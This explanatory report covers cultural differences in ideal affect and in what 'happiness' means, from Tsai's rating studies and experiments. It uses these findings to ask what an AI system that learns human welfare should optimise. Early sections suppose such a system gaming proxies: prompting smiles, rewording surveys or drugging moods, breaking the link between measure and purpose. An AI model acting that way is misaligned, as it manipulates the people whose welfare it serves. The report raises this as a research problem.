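# Cultural Differences in Ideal Emotion and in the Meaning of Happiness, and What a Welfare-Learning System Should Make of Them

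## Ideal emotion, meanings of happiness, and the problem for a system that learns welfare

Psychologists use the term "ideal affect" for how a person would like to feel, as opposed to how they actually feel. Some cultures value enthusiasm and elation more, while others place more value on peacefulness and serenity. Cultures also differ in what they understand happiness to be, and many languages use one word for both happiness and good luck. These differences matter for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values. A welfare-learning system, meaning an AI system that infers from human data what makes people's lives go well and acts to promote it, has to get its idea of happiness from people who do not all mean the same thing by the word.

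Suppose a system that learns welfare is trained on data about many people, some of whom others call happy. The people called happy smile, say in surveys that they are happy, feel good, and live in good circumstances (they are healthy, solvent, and on decent terms with their families). The people whom nobody calls happy mostly lack all four. Because the four occur together in the data, the system can learn to tell the two groups apart very accurately without settling which of the four things happiness is.

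A system with enough power could change each of them separately. It could coax people into smiling, or word the survey so that they say yes. It could alter their mood with a drug, or give them money and better health without changing their mood. "Make people happier" would then be at least four different instructions instead of one, and nothing in the training data determines which the system should follow.

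Smiles and survey answers are easy to discard because hardly anyone wants them for their own sake. Choosing between feeling good and living in good circumstances is harder. "Feeling good" also involves a further choice, which becomes clear when feelings are mapped.

### Feelings, ideals and conceptions

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Arousal is how active or inactive a person is while feeling it. Psychologists draw the two as axes at right angles and give each feeling a place on the plane. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, divide that plane into eight sectors:

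| Valence | Arousal | Example feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | High | excited, enthusiastic, elated |
| Pleasant | Middling | happy |
| Pleasant | Low | calm |
| Neutral | Low | idle |
| Unpleasant | Low | dull |
| Unpleasant | Middling | sad, unhappy |
| Unpleasant | High | fearful, nervous, hostile |
| Neutral | High | astonished, surprised |

Excited states (high-arousal positive, or HAP, in the studies) and calm states such as peacefulness and serenity (low-arousal positive, or LAP) are equally pleasant but sit at opposite ends of the arousal axis. The Association for Psychological Science's *Affect Valuation* contrasts people who surf with people who sunbathe, all of whom want to feel good. The word "happy" falls between the two groups of states. A system that has learned only that people want to be happy can therefore aim for pleasant feelings, but it has no information about how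 much arousal people want.

Actual affect is how a person feels, either at a given moment or on average, and ideal affect is how they would like to feel. To measure both, the Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai and her colleagues have people rate a list of states from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time) by how much they feel each one over a typical week. People then rate the same list by how much they would ideally like to feel each state. A harried nurse might give calm a 2 the first time and a 5 the second. In *Dynamics of ideal affect*, Tsai (2013) describes actual affect as a response to events and ideal affect as a goal.

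People's ratings of how they want to feel differ from their ratings of how they actually feel. In the original 2006 studies, the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.51, and people in every cultural group wanted to feel more positive and less negative than they did. In the 2025 analysis, which pooled more than 31,000 participants, ideal and actual affect were again distinct, and cultures differed more in ideal than in actual affect. If a welfare-learning system's data record only people's moods, they will miss much of this cultural disagreement, and the system may overestimate how much people agree about which feelings are good.

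Ideal emotions also vary with the situation. Tsai points out that someone who generally wants excitement may want calm during a difficult exchange with a colleague. A single measurement taken at such a moment would misrepresent what that person wants overall.

A person's or culture's conception of happiness, meaning what they take happiness to consist in, is distinct from their ideal affect but often follows it. Tsai quotes a European American student who just wants to be happy, which for this student normally means doing something exciting, and a Hong Kong student whose ideal state is to be "quiet, serene, happy and positive". Both use the word "happy", but a system that gave the Hong Kong student what the European American student wants would be making a mistake.

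But a person's conception of happiness may be about circumstances rather than feelings. A man may ideally like to feel calm and still think that a happy person is one whose harvest came in and whose children prospered. He uses "happy" in its fortune sense (good luck or favourable circumstances), while the two students use it in its feeling sense (a pleasant inner state). His ratings of ideal affect could not reveal this, because every item on the list is a feeling.

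### How a concept splinters

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has spent some years studying what a machine should do when a concept it has learned stops fitting the world. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as its example. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart. The definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together, and the heart was the easiest to check. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restore the patient to health. A police robot using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for multiple killings. People redefined death as the death of the brain, and they would have to redefine it again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

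This is concept splintering, which happens when features that went together in the cases from which someone learned a concept no longer go together in new situations. (Armstrong usually calls it "model splintering".) Concept extrapolation repairs this by extending the concept to the new situations while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Each extension that still fits all the old cases is a candidate extension.

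Armstrong regards happiness as a label for a bundle of correlated features. These include a sense of well-being, genuine smiles, the statement "I am happy", certain brain chemicals, and the success, safety or luck that tends to bring the feeling on. They also include things nobody bothers to mention, such as being a living creature whose experience and identity continue over time. Any of these features can be separated from the rest. People with frozen face muscles cannot smile but can certainly be happy, while a program that endlessly prints "I am happy" has one of the features and presumably none of the others.

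A toy example from Armstrong shows the stages. A system talks with people, who click "happy" or "disappointed" after each conversation. A happy click sets *h* = 1, and in the training data the reward *R* equals *h*.

1. The system notices that people who arrive in a good mood click "happy" more often. Its predictions improve, and it has no reason to doubt what its goal is.
2. It notices smiles, *s*, and finds that in the training data *s* matches *R* almost perfectly. The goal could now be clicks or smiles. So far this is harmless, because whatever produces one produces the other.
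3. It meets people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random. The two readings of the goal now recommend different actions.
4. The system becomes able to cause such cases itself, and its own choices break the correlation.

In general, two candidate extensions *r*₁ and *r*₂ satisfy *r*₁(*x*) = *r*₂(*x*) = *R*(*x*) for every case *x* in the training data but differ on some cases outside it. No amount of additional data of the old kind can decide between them. Armstrong also has a formula for detecting when the candidates have diverged seriously. The fourth stage is the main concern, because a system that optimizes a measure hard tends to break the link between the measure and its purpose. Franklin and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control.

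Armstrong also distinguishes labels that describe from labels that serve as goals. A psychologist might decide that the good moods of people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, are not quite happiness, and invent a separate term for them. This makes the vocabulary more precise and harms nobody. But if a powerful system is trying to increase "happiness", the same decision means it no longer protects these people's good moods, and it may sacrifice those moods to any other goal it has. The same would happen to the Hong Kong student's serenity if a system concluded that real happiness is the exciting kind and classified serenity as "low activation".

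Armstrong first suggests that the system choose by looking at why people value happiness. They value it as an inner state, so when smiles and feelings don't match, the system should follow the feelings. That seems right about smiles, but it doesn't help the system choose between excitement and calm, which are both inner states. It also rules out happiness as good fortune only by assuming from the start that happiness is a feeling. Armstrong also draws on people's preferences about their own values, such as preferences for consistency, simplicity and respect for the individual. If several candidates remain, the system should ask people, and where asking no longer helps, it should pursue a cautious mixture.

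Whether a concept has only one correct extension depends on the concept. In Filan's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which has at least two, the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy and the sensation of hot and cold. He also denies that human value has a true essence to be found. On that view, a successful extension of "happiness" is possible but not guaranteed, and a system could search indefinitely for the correct one.

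A technical point in the same interview explains why evidence from several cultures is useful. Suppose a classifier is trained on images of a zero above a zero, labelled "zero", and a one above a one, labelled "one". A human sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. The pixels contain hundreds, because any curve of either digit is enough to tell the images apart. If the system then sees unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits vary separately in practice. Similarly, a system trained within one culture might never learn that excitement, calm and good fortune are separable parts of what it has learned about happiness. Data from several cultures could show that they are separable, but not which of them the system should keep.

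No one has a finished method for the rest. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (August 2026), Armstrong was still setting out how a small research team might build one.

### Finland and Costa Rica

Human learners have the same trouble and mostly never notice it. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, on Slate Star Codex, starting with a puzzle from happiness research. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they experience, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are.

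Alexander does not conclude that happiness is an empty notion. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family and days full of hiking and surfing is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander imagines a child who learns the word from such pairs. These examples do not determine whether she has learned that happiness is a good opinion of one's life or frequent positive emotion. Yet if she is shown a Finn with a high opinion of his life and little positive emotion, and a Costa Rican with the reverse, she will have a view about which of them is happier, probably because of some accident in how she learned the word.

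Two such learners might never discover that they have different concepts of happiness. In Alexander's illustration, one scores Finland at 5 and Costa Rica at 4, while the other scores Costa Rica at 5 and Finland at 4.5. Both say without hesitation that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and they might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness. Alexander adds that a line of best fit between the two would be the objectively correct answer only if life evaluation and positive emotion were both exactly measurable and exactly equal in importance.

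The gap between the two countries' rankings has narrowed since Alexander wrote. Finland still leads the 2026 World Happiness Report, with an average life evaluation of 7.764, but Costa Rica has climbed from 23rd in 2023 to fourth (Wellbeing Research Centre, Oxford, 2026), so the pair now serves better as a thought experiment than as data. The ranking still reflects the sort of choice Alexander describes, because the report defines well-being by life evaluations together with positive and negative emotions but ranks countries by life evaluations alone (Scientific American, 2026).

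Alexander's essay begins with grip strength and arm strength. The person with the strongest grip does not have the strongest arm but is still very strong. By the end, the essay turns to moral systems and compares them to railway lines that share a track through the city and finish in opposite suburbs. The railway comparison fits excitement and calm better. They lie at opposite ends of the arousal axis, so a person cannot be at both extremes at once, and a life that maximizes elation in every hour has no room for serenity.

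### Three candidates and two questions

"Happiness" could therefore refer to more excitement, more calm, or better fortune. Made-up scores out of ten show how ordinary evidence fails to distinguish among these meanings.

| Life | Excitement | Calm | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good life | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| An ordinary bad life | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A life arranged for excitement | 10 | 2 | 4 |
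| A life arranged for calm | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| A life arranged for fortune | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a system scores each life as a weighted sum of the three columns, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The ordinary good life beats the ordinary bad one whatever the weights are, because it is ahead in every column. The system therefore couldn't learn anything about the weights from comparisons of that kind, even from a million of them. The ranking of the last three lives does depend on the weights. If all the weight is on one column, the life arranged for that column scores highest.

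Which of the three a system should extend, if any, depends partly on evidence about how deep the cultural differences go and whether people endorse their own ideals on reflection, and partly on arguments about what welfare is. A system might try to avoid choosing by aiming at an average of the three, but that may give neither of Tsai's two students what they wanted, even though it seems a fair way to settle a disagreement between cultures. The point halfway between elation and serenity on the map of feelings is a pleasant state of moderate arousal, which is different from both.

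## Questionnaires on how people want to feel

How far apart people's ideals are determines whether a halfway point between elation and serenity would disappoint anyone. Most measurements of this distance come from one questionnaire, the Affect Valuation Index, which first appeared in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* by Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006).

### Two questions and eight groups of feelings

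The index consists of the two sets of 1-to-5 ratings described earlier, one for actual and one for ideal affect. A 3 means half the time, or a moderate amount, and a 5 means all the time, or an extreme amount. The feelings cover all eight sectors of the map. A person's score for a sector is the average of their ratings for the words in it. In the 2025 meta-analysis, Tsai and colleagues use "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated" for excited states, and "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" for calm states. Someone who would like to be excited and enthusiastic most of the time (4) and elated half the time (3) scores 3.67 for ideal excitement.

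Across the full sample, people's ideal ratings averaged 3.54 for excited states, 3.95 for calm states and 4.23 for "happy", "content" and "satisfied", while their ratings of what they actually felt averaged 2.76, 3.06 and 3.20. So the average person would like noticeably more excitement than they have, but not nearly all the time. A welfare-learning system that took these answers to mean "excitement is good, supply as much as possible" would ignore the most useful information in them, which is the level people want. The answers are less clear about intensity because the labels mix how often with how much. A 4 could be a wish for frequent mild excitement or for strong excitement.

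Affect Valuation Theory, which goes with the index, distinguishes ideal from actual affect. It holds that culture has more influence on ideal affect and temperament on actual affect, and that people act, knowingly or not, to bring about the feelings they value. Few researchers have tested the claim about temperament.

Tsai predicted the direction of the cultural difference from an idea about the self. American culture encourages people to change their surroundings to suit their own preferences, and excitement helps them do that by getting them moving. East Asian cultures encourage people to adjust to others, and calm helps them do that by letting them stop acting and attend to what is around them. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) linked the ideals of excitement and calm to these goals of influencing and adjusting, but showing what causes what takes experiments, which the next section covers.

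### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

Some people keep to the middle of a rating scale and others go to the ends, and these habits differ between cultures. Ruby, Falk and colleagues (2012), in *Not all Collectivisms are Equal*, gave the index, with a nine-point scale, to students in Kyoto and Vancouver. The Japanese students rated their ideal excitement at 6.91 on average and the Euro-Canadians (Canadians of European descent) at 6.72. Tsai had predicted the opposite. But the Japanese students also rated calm higher, at 7.68 against 6.64, so the difference in excitement may only reflect a habit of giving high marks.

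The usual correction is ipsatizing, which expresses each rating relative to the same person's other ratings. If *x* is a person's rating of one feeling, *m* the average of all that person's ratings, and *s* their standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), the ipsatized score is

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Suppose Ana rates excited, calm and sad at 5, 3 and 1, while Ben rates them at 4, 3 and 2. Both average 3, but Ana's ratings spread twice as widely. Ipsatizing gives both of them the scores 1.22, 0 and −1.22. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* uses a milder correction that subtracts each person's average without dividing by the standard deviation, so Ana's and Ben's scores would still differ.

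If Ana really does want excitement more strongly than Ben, ipsatizing erases that difference. And because each person's ipsatized scores must average zero, rating one feeling lower raises that person's scores for some of the others. Ruby and colleagues prefer to ask only whether people within a culture rate excitement above calm, since ipsatized levels are hard to compare between cultures. Tsai and colleagues ipsatize when they compare groups, but they also compared raw scores and found a similar pattern.

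### The 2006 studies

The 2006 paper contains two studies. In one, European Americans valued excitement more and calm less than East Asian Americans did. The other compared European Americans, Chinese Americans and Hong Kong Chinese, and it also found that European Americans valued excitement more and calm less than the Hong Kong Chinese did. The groups did not differ significantly in how excited or calm they actually felt.

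The details fit together less well. European Americans valued excitement above calm in the American study but valued the two about equally in the Hong Kong study. East Asian Americans valued excitement less than European Americans did in the American study, whereas Chinese Americans in the Hong Kong study valued it as much as European Americans did. The Chinese Americans also valued calm more than the Hong Kong Chinese did, which is harder to explain if people absorb their ideals from the culture around them. Tsai, Knutson and Fung suggested that immigrant parents may hold more traditional ideas than people in present-day Hong Kong. This explanation could be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

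The 2006 paper also has the most direct evidence in this literature that ideals matter for welfare. In every group, people with a larger gap between ideal and actual affect had more symptoms of depression. Symptoms were linked mainly to the gap in excitement among European Americans, mainly to the gap in calm among Hong Kong Chinese, and to both gaps among Chinese Americans. These correlations suggest that a system that gave everyone the same boost in excitement would relieve the European Americans most. But they are only correlations, and depression could itself keep people from the feelings they value.

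### The 2025 meta-analysis

In December 2025 Tsai and colleagues published a far larger test. They analyzed individual answers rather than averaging published results. The answers came from 124 datasets in 88 reports, covering 31,034 people who filled in the index or something close to it between 2002 and 2023. They could place 20,798 of these people in one of three groups: 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians. Eighteen of the reports were unpublished, and many of the teams had collected their data for other purposes, so the cultural gaps are less likely to be due only to journals' preference for striking results.

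The table gives average ipsatized scores. Ideal scores are adjusted for how much people actually feel each state, and actual scores for how much they want to feel it. The last column gives the effect size *d* for European Americans compared with East Asians, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the within-group standard deviation.

| Feeling | European Americans | East Asian Americans | East Asians | *d* |
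|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: excited | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Ideal: calm | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Ideal: dull, sleepy, sluggish | −0.83 | −0.82 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Ideal: hostile, nervous, fearful | −0.89 | −0.88 | −0.81 | 0.22 |
| Actual: excited | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Actual: calm | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

As predicted, European Americans valued excitement more than East Asians did. The difference appeared whether or not Tsai was on the research team, among students and in the wider community, and in published and unpublished data.

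Contrary to the prediction, European Americans valued calm more than East Asians did. As recently as 2017, Tsai's *Ideal affect in daily life* reported that other research groups had replicated the cultural differences, though average levels varied between studies. When the pooled data are split by research team, European Americans and East Asians valued calm equally in datasets from Tsai's own team, while European Americans valued it more in datasets from other teams. Neither set reproduces the 2006 result. Tsai's team usually applies stricter criteria for who belongs to which cultural group, which might explain the discrepancy, but nobody has shown that it does.

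Tsai and colleagues think that European Americans have come to want calm more. Their ideal calm rose by 0.009 scale points a year (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.017), which over twenty years comes to 0.18 points, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Tsai and colleagues had predicted the rise because they had noticed more interest in calm in the Hong Kong study than in the American one, whose data they had collected before September 11, 2001. They mention terrorism, financial crises, political polarization, social media and the spread of meditation as possible causes, but did not test any of them. The evidence for the rise is weak. The confidence interval nearly touches zero, and the test of whether the trend differed between the three groups narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053). Different people also took part each year, so the rise could reflect a change in who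 was recruited.

Ipsatizing may also explain part of the surprising result. European Americans reject unpleasant states more firmly than East Asians do, and because ipsatizing makes each person's scores average zero, low scores for dullness and fear raise the scores for pleasant states, including calm. The raw scores show a similar pattern, which suggests that ipsatizing isn't the whole explanation.

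The largest gap in the table is in feeling dull, sleepy and sluggish, which East Asians mind less than European Americans do (*d* = 0.51). Comparing only excitement and calm misses this difference. No group wants these feelings much, but a system that tried hard to remove dull hours from everyone's week would be following European American priorities more closely than East Asian ones.

Groups differed less in actual affect than in ideal affect. For excitement and calm, the average *d* across all pairs of groups was 0.06 for how people feel and 0.18 for how they want to feel. This supports the premise that culture shapes ideals more than moods, but unevenly. For calm, the difference in mean scores between European Americans and East Asians is 0.06 for both actual and ideal affect. The *d* is larger for ideal calm only because people within a group vary less in their ideals than in their moods.

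All three groups also rated calm higher than excitement on average, including European Americans (0.98 against 0.68). "Americans want excitement, East Asians want calm" is therefore a poor summary of what either group wants most. The excitement and calm scores come from separate statistical models with different adjustments, so subtracting one from the other is not a proper test, although the full sample's unadjusted average was also higher for calm (3.95) than for excitement (3.54). Subtracting them anyway puts calm ahead by 0.30 among European Americans and 0.39 among East Asians, so some of the original contrast may survive as a difference in how much more people want calm than excitement.

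### From effect sizes to people

An effect size of 0.32 is hard to picture. If scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, three more familiar figures follow from *d*. Writing Φ(*z*) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*:

- The two distributions overlap by 2Φ(−*d*/2).
- A random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group with probability Φ(*d*/√2).
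- With groups of equal size, group membership explains *d*²/(*d*² + 4) of the variance.

For *d* = 0.32, the two groups' distributions overlap by 2Φ(−0.16), or about 87%. The chance that a randomly chosen European American values excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian is Φ(0.226), or 59%, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Group membership accounts for 0.102/4.102, or 2.5%, of the variance.

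| Comparison | *d* | Overlap | Higher group outscores lower | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: European Americans above East Asians | 0.15 | 94% | 54% | 0.6% |
| Excitement: European Americans above East Asians | 0.32 | 87% | 59% | 2.5% |
| Dullness: East Asians above European Americans | 0.51 | 80% | 64% | 6% |
| Excitement: South Koreans above Japanese | 0.85 | 67% | 73% | 15% |

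Because the scores are adjusted for actual affect, the 59% strictly applies to two people who feel equally excited in daily life. Careless or hasty answers add to the spread within groups, which makes *d* look smaller than it is. Psychologists estimate that kind of noise with Cronbach's alpha, which runs up to 1 and measures how well the items in a scale agree. Alpha was 0.70 for ideal excitement, and a rough correction (dividing 0.32 by the square root of 0.70) raises *d* to about 0.38 and the 59% to 61%.

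So knowing only that one user is European American and another is Japanese or Chinese gives a system very little evidence about which of them would like the more exciting week. Asking them would work much better. Small average differences can still matter when one decision affects millions of people, such as the choice of default tone for a widely used assistant.

### Whether the groups answer the same question

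Comparing averages makes sense only if the questionnaire works the same way in each group, which psychologists call measurement equivalence. The strong standard of equivalence has two requirements. A given difference in the underlying wish must change the answer to each item by the same amount in every group (equal loadings), and people with the same underlying wish must give the same answer whichever group they belong to (equal intercepts). With equal loadings alone, researchers can compare people within a group but not averages across groups.

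Tsai and colleagues tested 16 scales, eight for ideal affect and eight for actual affect. Nearly all had equal loadings across cultural groups, though the scale for actual high-arousal unpleasant feelings just missed the cutoff. Only five met the strong standard. They attribute this to habits in using rating scales, which is why they ipsatized the scores, measuring each rating relative to the person's own average.

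That remedy works well if the habits affect every item equally, but it can't correct for a single word whose translation is a little stronger or weaker than the original. "Elated" may be such a word, because many participants in earlier studies said they did not know what the similar word "euphoric" meant. The *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* also show that, after ipsatizing, the scale for ideal excitement failed even the test of equal loadings, with a loss of fit of 0.028 where the cutoff is 0.01. Ipsatizing distorts the correlations this test relies on, so the failure may be partly artificial. Still, the gap in valuing excitement, the most dependable finding in the field, rests on a scale that may not mean quite the same thing in each group. The gap is small enough (*d* = 0.32) for such a difference in meaning to matter.

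### Differences within the groups

East Asian groups differed widely in how much they valued excitement. South Koreans valued it most, with an adjusted score of 0.64, followed by Taiwanese at 0.59, Chinese at 0.53 and Japanese at 0.28. The gap between South Korea and Japan (*d* = 0.85) is more than twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole, and the South Korean average is close to the European American average of 0.68. Tsai and colleagues had expected South Koreans to stand out because South Korea has a large American military presence and because Christianity, which emphasizes excited states more than Buddhism does, is more common there. They had no data to test either explanation.

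The East Asian average therefore depends on who is in the sample. The *Supplemental Materials* list 8,321 East Asians, including 4,447 Chinese participants, about two thirds of them from Hong Kong, and only 607 Koreans. With more Koreans and fewer Japanese, the gap with European Americans would have been smaller.

Age and gender matter about as much as culture does. Ideal excitement was 0.006 points lower per year of age in all three groups. Over fifty years, the difference is 0.3 points, or more than a third of a standard deviation, which is comparable to the cultural gap. The data come from people of different ages at one time, so this could be a difference between generations instead of an effect of getting older. Ideal calm was flat with age among European Americans and fell slightly in the other two groups.

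Women valued calm more than men did, by 0.063 on the ipsatized scale. That is about as large as the gap in calm between European Americans and East Asians (0.06), which has attracted far more attention. European American men and women did not differ in how much they valued excitement. East Asian women valued it slightly more than East Asian men did, while East Asian American men valued it more than East Asian American women did.

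People who placed themselves higher in social status wanted less calm, by 0.037 points for each step on a five-step scale from lower to upper income. Tsai had predicted this because poorer people depend more on others and so value adjusting to them. She and her colleagues also offer a simpler explanation: poorer people are more tired and stressed and would like a rest. If so, the rating depends on present hardship, and the wish for calm might disappear if a system relieved that hardship. Higher status was not associated with wanting more excitement, although Tsai had expected it to be.

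### Mexico

Tsai's original account linked wanting to feel calm to collectivism, the tendency to define oneself through relationships and put group harmony first. But East Asian and American samples differ in many ways besides collectivism, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Mexicans are a better test because they are more collectivist than Americans or Canadians, yet the Latin American ideal of *simpatía* is to keep relationships pleasant by openly showing warmth and high spirits.

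Ruby and colleagues ran two studies with students, whose average ideal ratings on the nine-point scale were as follows.

| Group | Number | Excited | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican exchange students in Canada | 26 | 6.76 | 6.13 |
| Mexican students in Mexico | 54 | 7.21 | 6.71 |
| Hong Kong Chinese | 132 | 5.68 | 6.46 |
| Japanese | 34 | 6.91 | 7.68 |
| Euro-Canadians, compared with Hong Kong | 78 | 7.10 | 6.35 |
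| Euro-Canadians, compared with Japan | 94 | 6.72 | 6.64 |

Both Mexican groups preferred excitement to calm, while both East Asian groups preferred calm. Ruby and colleagues repeated the comparison with students in Mexico because the exchange students, who had chosen to live in Canada, might have been unusual. They conclude that either there are several kinds of collectivism or the contrast between individualism and collectivism is the wrong way to explain ideal affect. Either way, a system could not use how collectivist a country is to predict which feelings its people want.

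These samples are small, and small samples can give very different results. Two groups of Euro-Canadians at the same university answered the same questions, yet one preferred excitement to calm by 0.75 points and the other by only 0.08. That difference is larger than the Mexican preference for excitement in either study. The Mexican result is more credible because it appeared twice, but *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* (de Almeida and Uchida, 2021) describes a preference for excitement over calm as the general pattern in Latin American cultures, and the Mexican result is weak support for that claim.

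### Limits of the ratings and of the samples

To answer the index, people have to know how they would like to feel, and some may not. Others may report how they think a person ought to feel. Tsai asks people how they want to feel, while the psychologists Michael Eid and Ed Diener, in older research, asked which emotions are appropriate or desirable. A respondent in a hurry could easily treat these as the same question. Tsai and colleagues also report that in recent studies, European Americans said they were interested in calm but didn't show a matching preference for it in their choices.

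The ratings also don't make respondents choose between feelings. A respondent can give both excitement and calm a 5, and people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too (a correlation of 0.40 in the raw scores, some of which will be due to people who rate everything highly). This makes sense for an ordinary week, which has room for a party and a quiet Sunday. But when a system can supply more of one only by supplying less of the other, it can't tell from these ratings what people would give up, and the candidate extensions of "happiness" disagree on that choice. A world poll discussed in a later section comes closer, since it asked people directly about calm and exciting lives. The index also can't show whether people would keep their ideals after thinking them over, because it records only one answer on one day.

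Most of the world's population is also absent or barely represented in these studies. About 81% of the people in the meta-analysis lived in the United States, Canada or East Asia, and 61% came from university samples. Latin America contributed 1,105 people from three countries, South East Asia 325 from two, and Africa 208, all in Ghana. Tsai and colleagues list no data from South Asia, though they are now collecting some in India, as well as in Turkey and Jordan.

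## Experiments and behaviour: where emotional ideals come from and what they change

Ratings can show that two groups want different feelings, but not why they want them. Tsai argues that people want the feelings that suit what they are trying to do with others. Tsai, Miao and colleagues tested this explanation with a survey and three experiments in *Influence and Adjustment Goals* (2007).

On this account, influencing someone means asserting your own needs and getting the other person to change, while adjusting means holding back your own wishes and changing your behaviour to fit. Taking action raises physiological arousal and holding back lowers it. So in any culture, people who mean to influence others should want to feel excited, and people who mean to adjust should want to feel calm.

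### The survey

The survey covered 225 European American, 198 Asian American and 145 Hong Kong Chinese students. They filled in the Affect Valuation Index and rated how much various goals mattered to them, such as appearing confident (influence) or going along with what others want (adjustment). European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese differed more in their goals (effect size *d* = 1.08 for influence and 0.66 for adjustment) than in their ideal emotions (*d* = 0.27 for excitement and 0.39 for calm). All three groups still rated influence above adjustment.

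Tsai and colleagues then asked how much ideals still differed between people with similar goals. Holding influence goals constant halved the gap in ideal excitement, from 0.10 to 0.05 points, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. Holding adjustment goals constant reduced the gap in ideal calm less, from 0.13 to 0.10 points.

The correlations behind these results are weak. Influence goals correlated with ideal excitement at 0.23 and adjustment goals with ideal calm at 0.15, so goals account for roughly 5% and 2% of the differences between people. The result for calm also depends on ipsatizing, since European Americans rated calm higher than Hong Kong Chinese did in the raw averages (4.07 against 3.88) and lower only after the correction. In the pooled data, European Americans also no longer value calm less, so adjustment goals may have little difference left to explain.

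### Three experiments

A survey can't show whether goals change ideals, so the experiments assigned people their goals at random.

In the first, 90 women worked in pairs, each pair from the same cultural group. Both women had the same 16 cards, each with a different geometric figure. The "Leader" picked 12, arranged them in an order that made sense to her and described them one by one. The "Matcher" tried to reproduce the order. After eight cards the experimenter interrupted and asked both women how they felt and how they would ideally like to feel right now. Leaders wanted more excitement than Matchers (*d* = 0.45), and Matchers wanted more calm than Leaders, though not significantly (*d* = 0.35).

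In the first experiment, the word "leader" might itself have suggested excitement, and Matchers hadn't had to give up any preference of their own. The second experiment, with 94 women, fixed both problems by calling the roles A and B and having both women arrange the cards to their own liking before the follower had to take hers apart. This time both differences were significant (*d* = 0.45 for excitement and 0.39 for calm). The roles did not detectably change how excited or calm the women actually felt in either experiment.

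In the third experiment, 140 men and women chose a CD to listen to while they waited for a task. The experimenters had told them that they would either direct a partner in building an object from blocks or follow the partner's directions, though there was actually no partner. *Soundsplash* had a surfer on the cover and a blurb advertising high energy, while *Windchants* had a man meditating above a bay. The odds of choosing *Soundsplash* were 3.59 times as high among those preparing to direct as among those preparing to follow. If 30% of followers had chosen it, for example, about 61% of directors would have. European Americans' odds of choosing it were also 2.70 times those of Hong Kong Chinese.

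The card games are good evidence that a role can change what people want to feel, at least for a few minutes. The CD choice is weaker evidence, because the experimenters asked people to choose the disc that would help them most in their role. Someone could pick *Soundsplash* because it seemed useful, without thinking excitement was the better way to feel. None of the experiments had a neutral condition, so they can't show whether leading raised the wish for excitement or following lowered it.

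The experiments provide less direct evidence about cultures than about roles. The roles had similar effects in all three groups, and Tsai and colleagues suggest that people in some cultures face situations that call for influence more often than people in others. If so, the Hong Kong student and the European American student from the start of this report might want much the same things in the same situations. But with only about 15 pairs per group, the card games could easily have missed a moderate difference in how the groups responded. Tsai and colleagues propose a better test, which would follow new immigrants for years to see whether their goals change before their ideals do.

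Broader values may also affect which emotions a person wants. Tamir, Cieciuch and colleagues report initial evidence for this from 200 people in *Desired emotions across cultures*. In their study, people who valued openness to change wanted more interest and excitement, while people who valued tradition wanted more calm and less fear. This is compatible with Tsai's account, but it would give a different prediction for a devout traditionalist who runs a company.

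### Storybooks, classes and official smiles

If cultures teach emotional ideals, those ideals should appear in cultural products such as children's books. Best-selling American storybooks contain more excited faces, wider smiles and more exciting activities than best-selling Taiwanese ones, according to work that Tsai and colleagues summarize. In an experiment from the same work, children in both countries who had just heard one exciting story preferred exciting activities more than children who had heard a calm one, and they were more inclined to see an excited smile as happy.

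Adults' ideals can change too. Tsai describes an eight-week meditation class that raised the value people placed on calm without making them feel any calmer.

Politicians' official photographs show a similar contrast. In one comparison, 223 American leaders had more excited smiles than 266 Taiwanese and Chinese leaders. Another study measured the ideals of 1,267 students in ten nations and then, eight years later, coded the smiles of 3,372 legislators from those nations. Legislators smiled more excitedly where students valued excitement more, and more calmly where students valued calm more, even after controlling for democracy, human development and GDP per head. This result is less secure than the thousands of photographs suggest, because the comparison covers only ten nations, which is few for an analysis with three control variables.

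Storybooks and legislators' portraits show the emotions a culture displays, which can differ from those its members privately want to feel. A publisher knows what sells, and a legislator's photographer knows how a legislator is supposed to look. A system that learned ideals from these sources would learn the publicly approved ones.

### What people choose, and whom they trust

People's choices tend to reflect the feelings they value. Tsai reports that people who place more value on excitement prefer exciting music, choose exciting gums, lotions and drinks over calming ones, and give higher ratings to doctors who promote an energetic way of life. Blevins and Tsai, in *Neural Evidence for Cultural Variation in Emotion*, include hiring among these choices.

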